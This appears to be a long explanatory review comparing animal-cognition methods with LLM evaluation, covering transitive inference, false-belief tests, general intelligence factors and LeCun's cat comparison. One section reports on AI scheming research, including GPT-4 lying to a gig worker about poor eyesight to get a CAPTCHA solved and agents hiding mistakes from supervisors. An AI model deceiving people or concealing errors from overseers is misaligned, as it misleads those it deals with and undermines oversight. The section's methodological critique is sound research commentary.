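Millière and Rathkopf say that a demand counts as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Answering "1" or "2" is clearly separate from following grammar. Finding the next letter in a scrambled alphabet is harder to classify, because applying a familiar rule to an unfamiliar order is close to what Lewis and Mitchell wanted to measure. If the two sides disagree about this, they will have to agree on what analogical reasoning includes before an experiment can settle their dispute.

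Comparing gains across conditions can show whether help removes a specific limitation or just makes everything easier. On the nested sentences, extended reasoning raised Claude's score by 48.9 points for odd sentences and 13.7 points for plausible ones. The 35.2-point difference suggests that the shortage of computation had mainly affected Claude's handling of grammar, since it could partly rely on meaning when the sentences were plausible. Part of the difference may arise because the score for plausible sentences started at 80.9% and had less room to rise. Webb and colleagues' experiment would have been more informative with a third version of GPT-4 that could reason at length but not run code.

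When researchers can't isolate the factor behind a model's failure, the kinds of mistake it makes can help. In the box-searching test, Haznitrama and colleagues separate naming a box that doesn't exist, which suggests that the model misread the display, from reopening a box it had already found empty, which is the failure the test is meant to detect. Weaker models made more of the first mistake, and stronger models made more of the second. Millière and Rathkopf consider looking inside the model the most direct check, but they warn that a mechanism researchers find there may contribute little to what the model does.

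Auxiliary factors can excuse any failure if nobody has to test the excuse. An optimist can always think of another reason why a model might have failed, just as a sceptic can always explain away an animal's success. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as what a system can do under ideal conditions, so whether a system counts as competent depends on how much help those conditions may include. With enough examples, computing time and outside tools, almost any program could pass almost any test, but its success would be due to the help. Webb and colleagues could defend letting GPT-4 use code because they checked what it used the code for.

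An untested excuse should therefore leave open whether the model has the ability. GLM-5.3, for example, scored 29.5% on the harder scrambled alphabets, but Long and colleagues ran it only at its provider's default setting. More reasoning might help it, since GPT-5.4 rose from 89.33% to 99.17% on the easier half when its reasoning effort was raised from low to high. But GLM-5.3 was already the slowest of the five models, at about 64 seconds per puzzle on the easier half. That makes a shortage of computation less likely, although the slowness may only reflect slow hardware. Running it again with a larger reasoning allowance would be an easy way to find out. Until someone does, anyone choosing a model for similar work should go by the 29.5%.

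## What have tests given to both animals and AI systems shown?

Researchers have rarely given the same test to animals and to AI systems. The most thorough comparison involves transitive inference, which means concluding that A ranks above C after learning that A ranks above B and B above C. Piaget thought children could not reason this way until about age seven. Pigeons, monkeys and wasps have since passed a nonverbal version. GPT-4o failed a test modelled on the animal version, although it answered perfectly when researchers asked it the question in plain language.

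### How animals take the test

An experimenter can't tell a pigeon that picture A ranks above picture B, so the pigeon has to learn this from rewards. It sees two pictures at a time and gets food for pecking the right one. A is right when it appears with B, B when it appears with C, C with D, and D with E. After the pigeon has learned these four pairs, the experimenter shows it B and D together for the first time. If the pigeon pecks B, it seems to have worked out an order.

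The test needs at least five pictures because a bird can get any pair containing an end picture right just by remembering that A always earns food and E never does. B and D are each right in one pair and wrong in another, so neither has the better record. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* traces the design to a study of children that used rods of different lengths instead of pictures.

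In a standard test of transitive inference, animals learn to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and are then offered B and D together for the first time. In *Transitive Inference Formation in Pigeons* (von Fersen, Wynne and colleagues, 1991), all the pigeons chose B. Fish, jays, rats, macaques and chimpanzees do the same. Results for insects conflict. Tibbetts (2019) trained paper wasps on five colours, with an electric shock for the wrong colour in each pair, and the wasps preferred B to D. In *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength*, Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025) strapped 211 bees into small tubes and paired smells with sugar water. The bees responded equally to B and D under all three training schedules. An earlier study found the same in free-flying bees, so the restraint probably doesn't explain the result.

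### Passing without inference

Choosing B does not prove that an animal has inferred anything. Von Fersen and colleagues themselves proposed a simpler explanation, called value transfer. When two pictures appear together, some of the good reputation of the rewarded one rubs off on the other. In its simplest form,

V = r + t × V(partner)

where V is how attractive a picture is, r is how often choosing it would earn food, V(partner) is the attractiveness of the picture that beats it, and t is the share that rubs off. Suppose t is 0.2. A has no picture above it, so its V is 1. B's is 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.70, C's is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.64, and D's is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.63. (The 0.2 is invented, but any positive share gives B the edge.) A pigeon that pecks whichever picture attracts it more will choose B without having any idea of an order.

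The animal's own choices can have a similar effect. Because choosing A is always rewarded, a bird soon stops choosing B over A, and so makes few unrewarded choices of B. It keeps making mistakes with D against C for longer, because choosing C is rewarded only half the time. According to *Reinforcement accounts for transitive inference performance* (1995), a standard model of reward learning can reproduce the transitive choices in all the experiments published by then, but not the results of some further tests.

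To separate the explanations, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019), in *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, gave larger rewards for correct choices of lower-ranked pictures. Four macaques learned lists of seven pictures, A to G. A correct choice of A, the top picture, earned one drop of water, B earned two, and so on up to six for F. Choosing F therefore earned three drops on average (six against G, none against E) and choosing E earned two and a half, yet E was the right answer when they appeared together. A program that learned only from the amount of reward never got above 60%, even after almost 2,000 trials with every possible pair. The monkeys learned the order, though more slowly than when the rewards favoured the right answers.

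This rules out the possibility that the animals just go where the most water is, but they could still be ignoring the number of drops and counting right and wrong choices. In another experiment, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, first showed macaques only F and G, so that F built up a long record of success before the monkeys saw the rest of the list. A learner that relied on such a record should then have overrated F, but the monkeys learned the list normally.

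Lazareva's *Transitive inference in pigeons* measured how strongly the birds associated B and D with food, and the measurements did not predict which one they chose. But Drake University's *relational learning*, a page about Lazareva's laboratory, reports that damage to the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, impaired only the pigeons that were not relying on reward values. Pigeons apparently pass the test in different ways, so "pigeons can do transitive inference" describes their choices correctly but oversimplifies how they make them. For the same reason, Tibbetts, quoted in Happy Neuron's *Can wasps make deductions?*, said that the team did not claim the wasps used logical deduction.

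### GPT-4o takes the test

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who test LLMs should learn from this sort of detective work. They draw five principles from research on animals:

1. Design controls as if you wanted to prove yourself wrong. In a 1967 study, chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched a sample more than 90% of the time. Further tests showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules about which picture to pick when, and had not learned to match.
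2. Vary the materials. When researchers tested whether macaques could judge the number of items in a display, they needed seven sets of pictures to make sure that the animals weren't going by the size of the items or the amount of ink.
3. Study the failures, since the kind of mistake a subject makes helps to predict where it will go wrong next.
4. Keep behaviour apart from mechanism. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey and do it less as the pups grow. Biologists call this "functional" teaching, because it works like teaching whether or not the adult knows what the pup knows.
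5. Meet the subject where it is. Nobody should judge a fish by its cycling.

They then tested the principles on GPT-4o. In the easiest version, they asked it directly about a short chain of letters. In the next, they gave it six statements ranking seven items and asked about every pair. The items were animals in their true order of size, animals in the reverse order, or random strings of eight characters. In the version closest to the pigeon experiments, the model chose between two unrelated words and was told "correct" or "incorrect". It had ten trials on each of six neighbouring pairs, in mixed order, and was then tested on new pairs.

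| Test | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain questions about letters | 100% |
| Animals in true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Pairs of words, learned by trial and error | 40% |

Guessing would give 50%, and *Position* treats the model's 40% score as roughly chance. The model usually learned the pairs within three to five attempts, so the low score was not due to a failure to learn them. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability to make transitive inferences.

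The drop from 97% to 78% is good evidence of a real weakness. Reasoning from the premise that a mouse is bigger than a dog and a dog bigger than a horse requires exactly the same logic as reasoning from the true order, so the drop must come from what the model knows about animals. People also have trouble reasoning from premises that contradict what they know.

The 40% is harder to interpret because nobody told the model that the words had an order. "Lamp" could beat "river" and "river" could beat "spoon" without "lamp" beating "spoon", just as rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. A pigeon that chooses B over D is therefore showing a habit of treating things as ranked, not deducing something that had to be true. This habit is useful to an animal that has to compare foods or rivals, but GPT-4o did not show it here. Rane and colleagues also didn't give the word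 game to people, some of whom might have missed the order as well. The test is slightly at odds with their fifth principle, since it takes away the words with which the model performs best.

### Learning slowly and being told

Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, offer a clue to why a model might learn the pairs but miss the order. They trained tiny networks of the kind used in LLMs on neighbouring pairs from a list of seven images. Some networks were trained on the same list throughout, so they could gradually store the ranking in their weights, the internal settings that training adjusts. These networks correctly ranked pairs they had not been trained on. Like many animals, they did better when the two items were far apart in the list or when one was at an end.

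Other networks were given a newly shuffled list each time, with the neighbouring pairs laid out in the input. They learned to look up the matching pair and copy its label, which gave almost perfect results on neighbouring pairs but no transitive inference on new ones, except where an end item gave the answer away. Networks that also practised on distant pairs did learn to infer, so the others were capable of it, but copying was enough for the training they had. GPT-4o in the word game resembles the networks that copied, since it had the pairs only in its conversation and repeated them well, but nobody looked inside it to check whether it works the same way.

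Geerts and colleagues also tested seven LLMs, which had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. Asking a model to imagine the items on a number line helped more than asking it to imagine them on a circle, which loops back to its start. All but the smallest model benefited.

The closest thing to a test of newer models is *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which compared people with 22 open-weight LLMs. It uses the way the distance between two items in an order affects how hard they are to compare. Someone who has the order in memory finds distant items easier to compare, as most people know at once that a windmill is bigger than a toaster. Someone who has just read that Leo is taller than Max, Max taller than Owen and Owen taller than Zoe has to link the statements one by one, so Leo and Zoe are harder to compare than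 Leo and Owen.

Forty people showed both patterns, with higher accuracy on distant pairs from a list they had learned by practice and lower accuracy on distant pairs from a new list displayed in front of them. So did 15 of the 18 LLMs compared in this way, for which facts such as the populations of countries replaced the practised list. Most of the models did worse when the displayed order contradicted what they had learned, as GPT-4o had with its reversed animals. Reasoning step by step raised accuracy in 98 of 110 combinations of model and subject.

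That is a closer resemblance between people and LLMs than the GPT-4o results suggested. This evidence does not replace the word game, because the models either knew the order from their training or could read the relations in the prompt, so they never had to discover the order by trial and error. The results also don't entirely agree. Rane and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better on distant pairs even with random strings, where the other pattern would be expected.

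As far as Russin and colleagues know, no animal has shown the pattern associated with linking statements one by one. Animals may be unable to link statements this way, or researchers may not have given them the chance. Phillips (2022), in *Transitive inference in non-humans?*, points out that animals learn one list over many rewarded trials, while an adult in the usual human test sees a new set of relations each time and must combine them at once. Phillips suggests a fairer test, in which a monkey sees all the pairs on a screen with a red dot beside the higher-ranked picture in each. If a monkey practised on several lists and then got a new list right at the first attempt, it would be doing something much closer to what people do.

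### Agents in a virtual animal laboratory

Matthew Crosby, Marta Halina and colleagues built the Animal-AI Environment for a 2019 competition that gave AI agents 900 tests, modelled largely on animal experiments. The environment is a simulated arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes, where an agent sees from the viewpoint of a simulated creature and has to reach a ball that stands for food. In some tests, the agent has to move away from food it can see to get round a transparent barrier. In others, the food rolls out of sight or the lights go out. Entrants could train their agents in the arena however they liked, but did not see the tests beforehand.

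In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave a selection of the tests to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared their results with those of 30 of the agents. The two groups did about equally well on simple navigation. The children did much better at going round obstacles, working out where food must be by ruling out other places, and keeping track of food that had disappeared. Both groups did badly when they had to use an object as a tool.

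The agents were reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, and their only experience was in the arena. The children had years of practice at looking for lost things, so the gap doesn't show how quickly either would learn from the same start. Six-year-olds are also well past the age at which hidden toys confuse children. But the result does show which problems the agents' training had left unsolved, which a single total score would have hidden.

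In 2024 Voudouris, Lucy Cheke and others tested three LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) in the arena. Each model received pictures of what the creature could see and replied with simple commands to turn or go forward. The models solved some of the tasks without special training, but the children did better. All three models are now old. No real dog or crow has taken these tests in the arena, so animals contribute only the design of the experiments to this comparison. Their own scores come from tests with physical apparatus, which a crow can smell and touch, and during which it can get bored.

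### Reading minds or reading cues

The dispute about whether chimpanzees understand what others see closely resembles one about LLMs. In both, the evidence that is hardest to explain away is supposed to come from tests of false belief, in which someone acts on a belief that is no longer true.

In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans while a camera tracked their eyes. In one film, a person watches someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the person is away, the costumed figure moves and then leaves. The person then comes back with a stick. The apes tended to look first at the haystack where the person would wrongly expect the figure to be. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes replied that features of the films, such as movement and colour, could have drawn the apes' gaze even if they weren't thinking about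 beliefs.

In 2019, Kano and colleagues tested whether apes use their own experience to predict what someone else will do. Apes first handled a screen that looked solid from a distance. For some it was solid, and for others it was see-through from close up. All the apes then watched the same film, in which an actor went behind such a screen while someone moved an object. Only the apes that knew the screen as solid looked where an actor who had not seen the move would search. Since both groups saw the same film, the difference must have come from their own experience of the screen. Sceptics can still ask whether an ape needs the idea of a belief to expect that a person can't see something.

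Lucrezia Lonardo and colleagues (2021) had a person point 260 dogs to an empty bucket. Sometimes the person knew that the food had been moved, and sometimes they had missed the move and thought it was still there. The dogs told the two situations apart, following the bad advice more often when the person was mistaken, but terriers followed it more often when the person knew. It is hard to call either response correct, because it is unclear what a dog that understood the person's mistake should do with their advice.

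Researchers give LLMs the same kind of problem as a written story. Michal Kosinski gave models 40 false-belief tasks, each with matched versions in which nobody was mistaken, and counted a task as solved only if a model answered every version correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% in 2023, about as many as six-year-olds. Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes to a story could make an earlier model fail. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and someone who has not looked inside reads the label. The model correctly predicted that this person would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted chocolate, although the person could now see the popcorn.

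Ullman's transparent bag is the same kind of control for the models as Kano's screen was for the apes, since it changes what a character can see and almost nothing else. The apes passed their control, but the model failed. A newer model might well pass, but the altered stories have been public since 2023, so it could pass because they were in its training data.

Games are a harder test, because the right move depends on an opponent whose play keeps changing. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and LLMs played an employee who decides in each round whether to work or shirk. The employer, who decides whether to inspect, was a program that adapted to the player's choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 people. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted its depth of reasoning to cleverer opponents and did better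 than people, who may have done worse partly because they had only three seconds for each move.

Even here, a good score can mislead. When the researchers told the weaker models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, DeepSeek's average payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini's from 14.2 to 22.4. Better prediction doesn't explain the improvement, because DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance. Players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped by making the models less repetitive.

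### Signing apes and scheming machines

Chimpanzees cannot make the sounds of speech, so in 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a young chimpanzee called Washoe in Nevada and teaching her American Sign Language. She learned about 130 signs. On seeing a swan, she reportedly signed "water" and then "bird". Many people thought she had invented a new word, but she could have been naming the water and the bird separately.

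Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, set out to get better evidence with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned about 125 signs, and his teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations. Terrace at first believed that Nim was making sentences, but when he went through the videotapes slowly, he noticed that the teachers had usually signed just before Nim did, often with the same signs. Only about 12% of Nim's signing was spontaneous. Children's sentences get longer as they learn to talk, but Nim's utterances stayed at between one and two signs on average, and when he strung many signs together, he mostly repeated himself to get food. In 1979 Terrace and colleagues reported that they had found no good evidence of sentences, and that films of other signing apes showed similar prompting.

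The Gardners objected that Nim had been passed between some 60 teachers and drilled in a bare room, so his failure was weak evidence about Washoe. The objection was fair, and Leavens and colleagues later made the same complaint about upbringing in ape-child comparisons. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to use a keyboard of symbols by watching his mother's lessons, was tested on 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for him to have guessed. He carried out 72% of them, and a two-year-old girl carried out 66%. Terrace later worked on the macaque experiments with the reversed rewards, and he and his colleagues argued that monkeys do more than learn associations.

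AI scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the system's developers did not intend. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, argued that research on scheming was repeating the mistakes of the ape-language projects. They said researchers in both fields credited their subjects with human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and description, and had no strong theory of what would count as the ability in question.

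An incident from 2023 shows how an anecdote can mislead. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, in a safety test, had got a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) by claiming to have poor eyesight. The story spread widely as a case of a machine deciding to deceive someone, but a person running the test had operated the web browser for the model and given it hints, much as Nim's teachers had signed first. The model came up with the lie itself, but only a comparison with runs without the hints could show how much of the plan was its own.

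The comparison with apes has limits because the risks differ. Misjudging whether Washoe could make a sentence put nobody in danger, but a developer who overlooks a scheming model may face serious consequences, so it can be sensible to take precautions on evidence that would not convince a scientist. An AI agent that hides its mistakes from its supervisors also does harm whatever went on inside it. The meerkat researchers' term "functional deception" is useful here because it would let a safety team report what a model did, and act on it, without deciding whether the model intended anything. Summerfield and colleagues criticised the methods of studies published by mid-2025, so their criticism is not evidence that later models do not scheme.

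### Do animal methods suit a machine made of language?

It may seem perverse to test LLMs, which learned from an enormous amount of text and work through language, with methods that animal psychologists developed for subjects that can't talk. This objection applies to nearly all the work described so far. Rane and colleagues answer that these methods have already been adapted to all the extremely different creatures that animal researchers study. They concede that the results may turn out less interesting than they hope.

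An LLM's fluency can make its abilities hard to judge. GPT-4o can define transitive inference persuasively, and people may be tempted to accept the definition as evidence that it can make such inferences. Researchers can judge a pigeon only by its behaviour. Tests that depend less on wording can show whether an LLM still answers well without familiar phrases.

The principles of animal testing transfer to AI systems better than the tasks do. Researchers can look for rival explanations, vary the materials and study errors whether or not the subject can speak. Reusing a task designed for pigeons is riskier, because a small change of format can change what a test measures. In Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically*, Lazareva says that many species that pass transitive inference tests struggle with a task that sounds almost identical. They learn that a triangle goes with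 a red square and the red square with a cross, and must then match the triangle to the cross. If two such similar tasks differ that much for a pigeon, a word game may not measure the same thing in GPT-4o as pecking at pictures does in a bird.

Voudouris and colleagues want to build a comparative science that covers people, animals and AI systems. They start from what they call the cognition thesis, the idea that very different kinds of system can have cognition if their parts are arranged in the right way. Researchers have already extended the study of cognition from primates and birds to bees, and more recently to plants and slime moulds. Voudouris and colleagues see AI systems as the next step, and as a chance to find out which arrangements matter for cognition.

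Resemblance to humans is weaker evidence of a shared method in an LLM than in an ape. If a chimpanzee and a child solve a problem with the same pattern of errors, they may well have inherited the same way of solving it, whereas an LLM that makes human errors may have picked them up from human writing. The small networks that Geerts and colleagues trained avoid this problem because they learned only from images and labels. They still found distant pairs easier than close ones, as monkeys and pigeons do, and they can't have learned this by imitation.

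## Can animals, people and AI systems be placed on one scale?

When a pigeon and GPT-4o have taken roughly the same test, people tend to ask which is more intelligent overall. Answering that requires a single scale, which makes sense only if scores on different abilities rise and fall together within each group. Otherwise, a total mostly reflects which abilities the tester chose to count. The tests must also measure the same thing in every group, or equal scores don't mean equal ability.

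People satisfy the first condition, since that is what the general factor, g, describes. Psychologists began looking for a similar factor in rats and mice in the 1930s, and several teams have recently looked for one in LLMs.

### A general factor in animals

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the animal evidence. It uses g for the factor found by comparing individuals of one species, and G for the factor found by comparing whole species.

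Among non-human animals, the evidence for g is strongest in mice. In the standard battery, a mouse learns to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, find its way through a maze, tell smells apart and navigate a pool of water. Mice that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, and one factor usually accounts for 30 to 40% of the differences between them. Louis Matzel and colleagues tested whether this factor reflected physical fitness or boldness. They took 21 other measurements of 43 mice, including running speed, balance and reactions to stress, and found that activity, senses, physique and fear did not explain the factor. In a later study, mice that scored high on the factor were also better at working out what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out the familiar ones.

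The evidence from primates is mixed. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found no general factor in either group. William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees most of the same tests, analysed the scores differently and found a general factor, which held up when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. Psychologists have found a general factor in hundreds of studies of people, so a method that misses it in children could miss it in chimpanzees too. *A Modular Mind?* also found that no single factor explained individual results from seven primate species.

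The sceptics have a good summary statistic. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, collected 555 correlations between pairs of animal tests and found an average of only 0.185, which they call "relatively weak support" for general intelligence. That sounds incompatible with a factor that explains a third of the differences, but it isn't. If a battery has n tests and every pair of them correlates at r, the first principal component (a common way of calculating the general factor) explains this share of the variation:

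share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With six tests and an average correlation of 0.185, the first component accounts for 32% of the variance. It would account for 17% even if the tests were uncorrelated, since each test contributes one sixth of the total. Human test batteries are longer. With 13 tests, a share of 40% requires an average correlation of 0.35, nearly twice the animal figure. Comparing "30 to 40% in mice" with "about 40% in people" therefore makes the two look more alike than they are.

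Peñaherrera-Aguirre (2024) cites a reanalysis that extended Poirier and colleagues' data and found a general factor explaining 30% of the variation across 12 kinds of animal. Depending on how the reanalysts calculated the factor, they and Poirier's team may largely be describing the same weak pattern in different ways.

The true correlations could also be higher than 0.185. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* points out that low correlations between tasks may only reflect imprecise measurement. Psychologists have a standard formula for this:

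observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is how closely a test's results match when the same subjects take it again. If two tests each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.37 between the abilities they measure would show up as 0.185. Most animal studies don't report reliability, so we can't tell how much of the weakness of the correlations comes from the tests.

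*General cognitive performance declines with female age* notes that the general intelligence factor, g, changes with the choice of tasks and could appear simply because several tasks depend on associative learning. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait. This view is compatible with performance on different tasks being correlated.

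The evidence for a single scale looks stronger in comparisons between species. Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled published results from nine kinds of laboratory problem for 24 groups of primates. A single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, and great apes ranked highest. Simon Reader and colleagues counted published reports of 62 primate species innovating, using tools, learning from each other, extracting hidden food and deceiving each other. One factor explained 65% of the variation. Both factors correlate with brain size.

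This is the closest anyone has come to one scale for many species, but it covers only primates, which all have similar eyes and hands. Burkart and colleagues also warn that a general factor will explain more of the variance in a more varied sample, so the 65% that G explains across lemurs, monkeys and apes doesn't mean it is stronger than human g. Among other concerns, Arden and Zietsch (2017) question the ranking of species in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. In another commentary on the review, Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina cite studies of grackles and New Caledonian crows in which flexible behaviour did not go together with innovation, problem-solving skill or brain size.

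### A general factor in language models

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac treated LLMs like people taking a battery of tests. They analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation. As Krakauer (2026) describes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, they concluded that the factor was closer to achievement, meaning acquired knowledge, than to intelligence. Haznitrama and colleagues later found a factor that explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

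By this measure, LLMs have a much stronger general factor than people do. But there are good reasons to expect one in a group of LLMs, whatever goes on inside them. If children aged 3 to 15 took a test battery and we ignored their ages, their scores for vocabulary, arithmetic and memory would correlate very strongly, mainly because older children are better at everything. Model releases are similar, because developers build each model to beat the last, train them on much the same internet text and work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks.

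Krakauer tried to correct for part of this by allowing for each model's release date. Across 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation before the correction and 77% after it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor on a large public leaderboard appeared to mostly reflect model size, meaning the number of internal settings a model has. The factor disappeared in a statistical model that allowed for size separately.

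The general factor may also be weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. The 64% figure comes from four models, which Krakauer concedes is too few to confirm anything.

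Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of hidden specialisation. The average is not good evidence of that, because the method almost guarantees it. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it leaves each model with five remaining scores that add up to nearly zero, and a model that is above par on one must be below par on others. For five tests the expected average is −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The individual correlations are more interesting, because competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming.

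### Why two general factors don't make one scale

Suppose that mice, people and LLMs each had a perfect general factor. That still wouldn't put them on the same scale. Here are invented scores for two groups on two tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60, 70, 80 | 10, 12, 14 |
| Group B | 10, 12, 14 | 60, 70, 80 |

Within each group, scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, so whoever is best at one is best at the other. If you pool the groups, the correlation becomes −0.95. If Test 1 counts for 70% of the total, the worst member of A (45) beats the best member of B (33.8). If it counts for 30%, every member of B beats every member of A. Neither group's general factor determines which weighting to use.

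The test also has to work the same way in each group. In item response theory, the statistical theory behind many modern exams, the simplest formula for the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the ability of the person answering and b is the difficulty of the question. When θ = b, the chance is 50%. Suppose picture puzzles have b = −1 for people and b = 1 for a model. A person and a model who both have θ = 0 will then get 73% and 27% of the picture puzzles right. Someone who assumed that the puzzles were equally hard for both would conclude that the person was far more able. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes the general point that these ability estimates are relative to the population used to calculate them, so they aren't properly comparable with another population's, even on the same battery.

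Haznitrama and colleagues' data suggest that this happens. They checked whether the versions of their tests that were hard for eleven people were also hard for ten models. A typical pair of people agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 matched people about as well, at 0.79 and 0.72. The other eight models had correlations near zero or negative, so they often did relatively well where people struggled. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were among the strongest models in the study, so newer models may match people more closely, but that would need checking.

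The causes of g could also differ. In mice, g correlates with attention and working memory, while in LLMs it correlates with size and release date. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* notes that it is unclear whether the same mechanisms link test scores even across animal species, since other animals may rely more on associative learning while people look for rules.

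### Two arguments that there is nothing to rank

In Arnold's interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane says he thinks the idea of a single scale misunderstands the word "intelligent". He says it is an evaluative concept, like "moral" or "rational", that describes how well someone does a piece of thinking. What counts as doing it well depends on the context, and a person who reasons badly about mathematics may be very good at understanding other people. In his view, scientists can study human cognitive capacities, but intelligence is not a further, hidden thing for them to discover and build into a machine. Crane concludes that no scale could rank people, machines and animals, and that the idea of superintelligence therefore fails.

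The psychologist Alison Gopnik makes a similar comparison in ThePrint's *AI thinks it’s smart. Chimps may beg to differ*, likening intelligence to nobility, a social idea that confused rank with good character.

Crane's point explains why people can agree on all the test results and still disagree about who is cleverer. But some evaluative terms can be measured. "Good at chess" is evaluative, and chess ratings predict who will win. Crane fairly calls IQ a narrow stipulation, but it does predict school results. For animals and machines, however, there is no outcome that one score would predict in all of them.

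The conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow either. If one system did better than another at every cognitive task, it would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted. Worrying about an AI that outperforms people at everything that matters for gaining power does not require a scale that also ranks bacteria.

Biologists have a different objection, that evolution doesn't produce intelligence in general. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020) argues that there is not "one cognition" and that particular skills evolve separately in response to particular problems. Several well-known theories instead hold that a single cause, such as living in complicated groups or becoming domesticated, made some species smarter in general. Chimpanzees keep track of what others can see, but unless they have lived closely with people, they do not follow a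 pointing finger to hidden food as reliably as dogs do. That is odd if both skills come from one general ability, but it makes sense if dogs evolved alongside people who point, while wild chimpanzees compete for food and have little reason to tell each other where it is.

Counterexamples like these rule out a perfect ranking, but they don't refute a general factor, just as a brilliant pianist who can't do algebra doesn't refute human g. An average correlation of 0.185 between animal tests is consistent with both sides being partly right, because it is positive but weak enough for dogs to beat chimpanzees at some things.

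### Is a cat smarter than a language model?

In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the leading AI systems were less intelligent than a house cat. He argued that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, and some ability to reason and plan, and that the AI systems had none of these.

Some parts of this claim have held up better than others, and the part about reasoning is now the weakest. An LLM has disproved an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture, while cats mostly fail the standard task of working out where a hidden treat went. It is also hard to deny that models in the GPT-6 series can plan, since GPT-6.2 got full marks on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But those games are small and predictable, whereas a cat stalking a bird has to plan around something that is trying to get away.

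Whether an AI system has memory depends on what counts as part of the system. GPT-6 Astra did much better on those games when the software around it preserved its reasoning between moves. A cat's memory is in its brain, whereas this record is kept in files outside the model. Anyone who counts the software as part of the AI system will say that the system remembers, at least for as long as the files are kept.

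LeCun's claim is still plausible for the physical world, but mostly untested. LLMs from 2024 did worse than children on the Animal-AI tests, but no cat has taken those tests. A model can correctly describe how to jump onto a narrow shelf, but that is a different ability from making the jump. Nobody has a test of "understanding the physical world" that a cat and an LLM could both take on equal terms.

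LeCun compared cats and LLMs on four abilities, all of which cats need. Someone who picked translation, programming, chemistry and arithmetic would have ranked the LLMs higher, even in 2024. LeCun has also argued that human intelligence is specialised, which is in tension with ranking a cat and a chatbot on a single scale. The columnist F. D. Flam points out in ThePrint that people can't even agree whether cats or dogs are more intelligent, because the answer depends on which abilities they value.

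### Ability profiles

The alternative is to give each system a separate entry for each ability and leave out the total. Here is a rough profile of a crow, a person and a current LLM agent, meaning an LLM with software that lets it take actions:

| Ability | Crow family | Person | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a tool for a physical job | New Caledonian crows make hooked tools | Yes | No fair test: it has no body |
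| Recognising that two pairs share a relation | Hooded crows matched such pairs without specific training | Yes; preschool children understand simple analogies | GPT-5.4 got 97–99% on letter-string analogies, a different test |
| Learning an unfamiliar computer game | No fair test | Sets the ARC-AGI-3 baseline | GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Remembering a particular event days later | Scrub jays recall what food they hid, where and when | Yes, with many errors | No fair test: it depends on what the software saves |
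| Doing a research group's work | No meaningful test | Sets the staff standard | 65% to 82% of the standard for two leading models |

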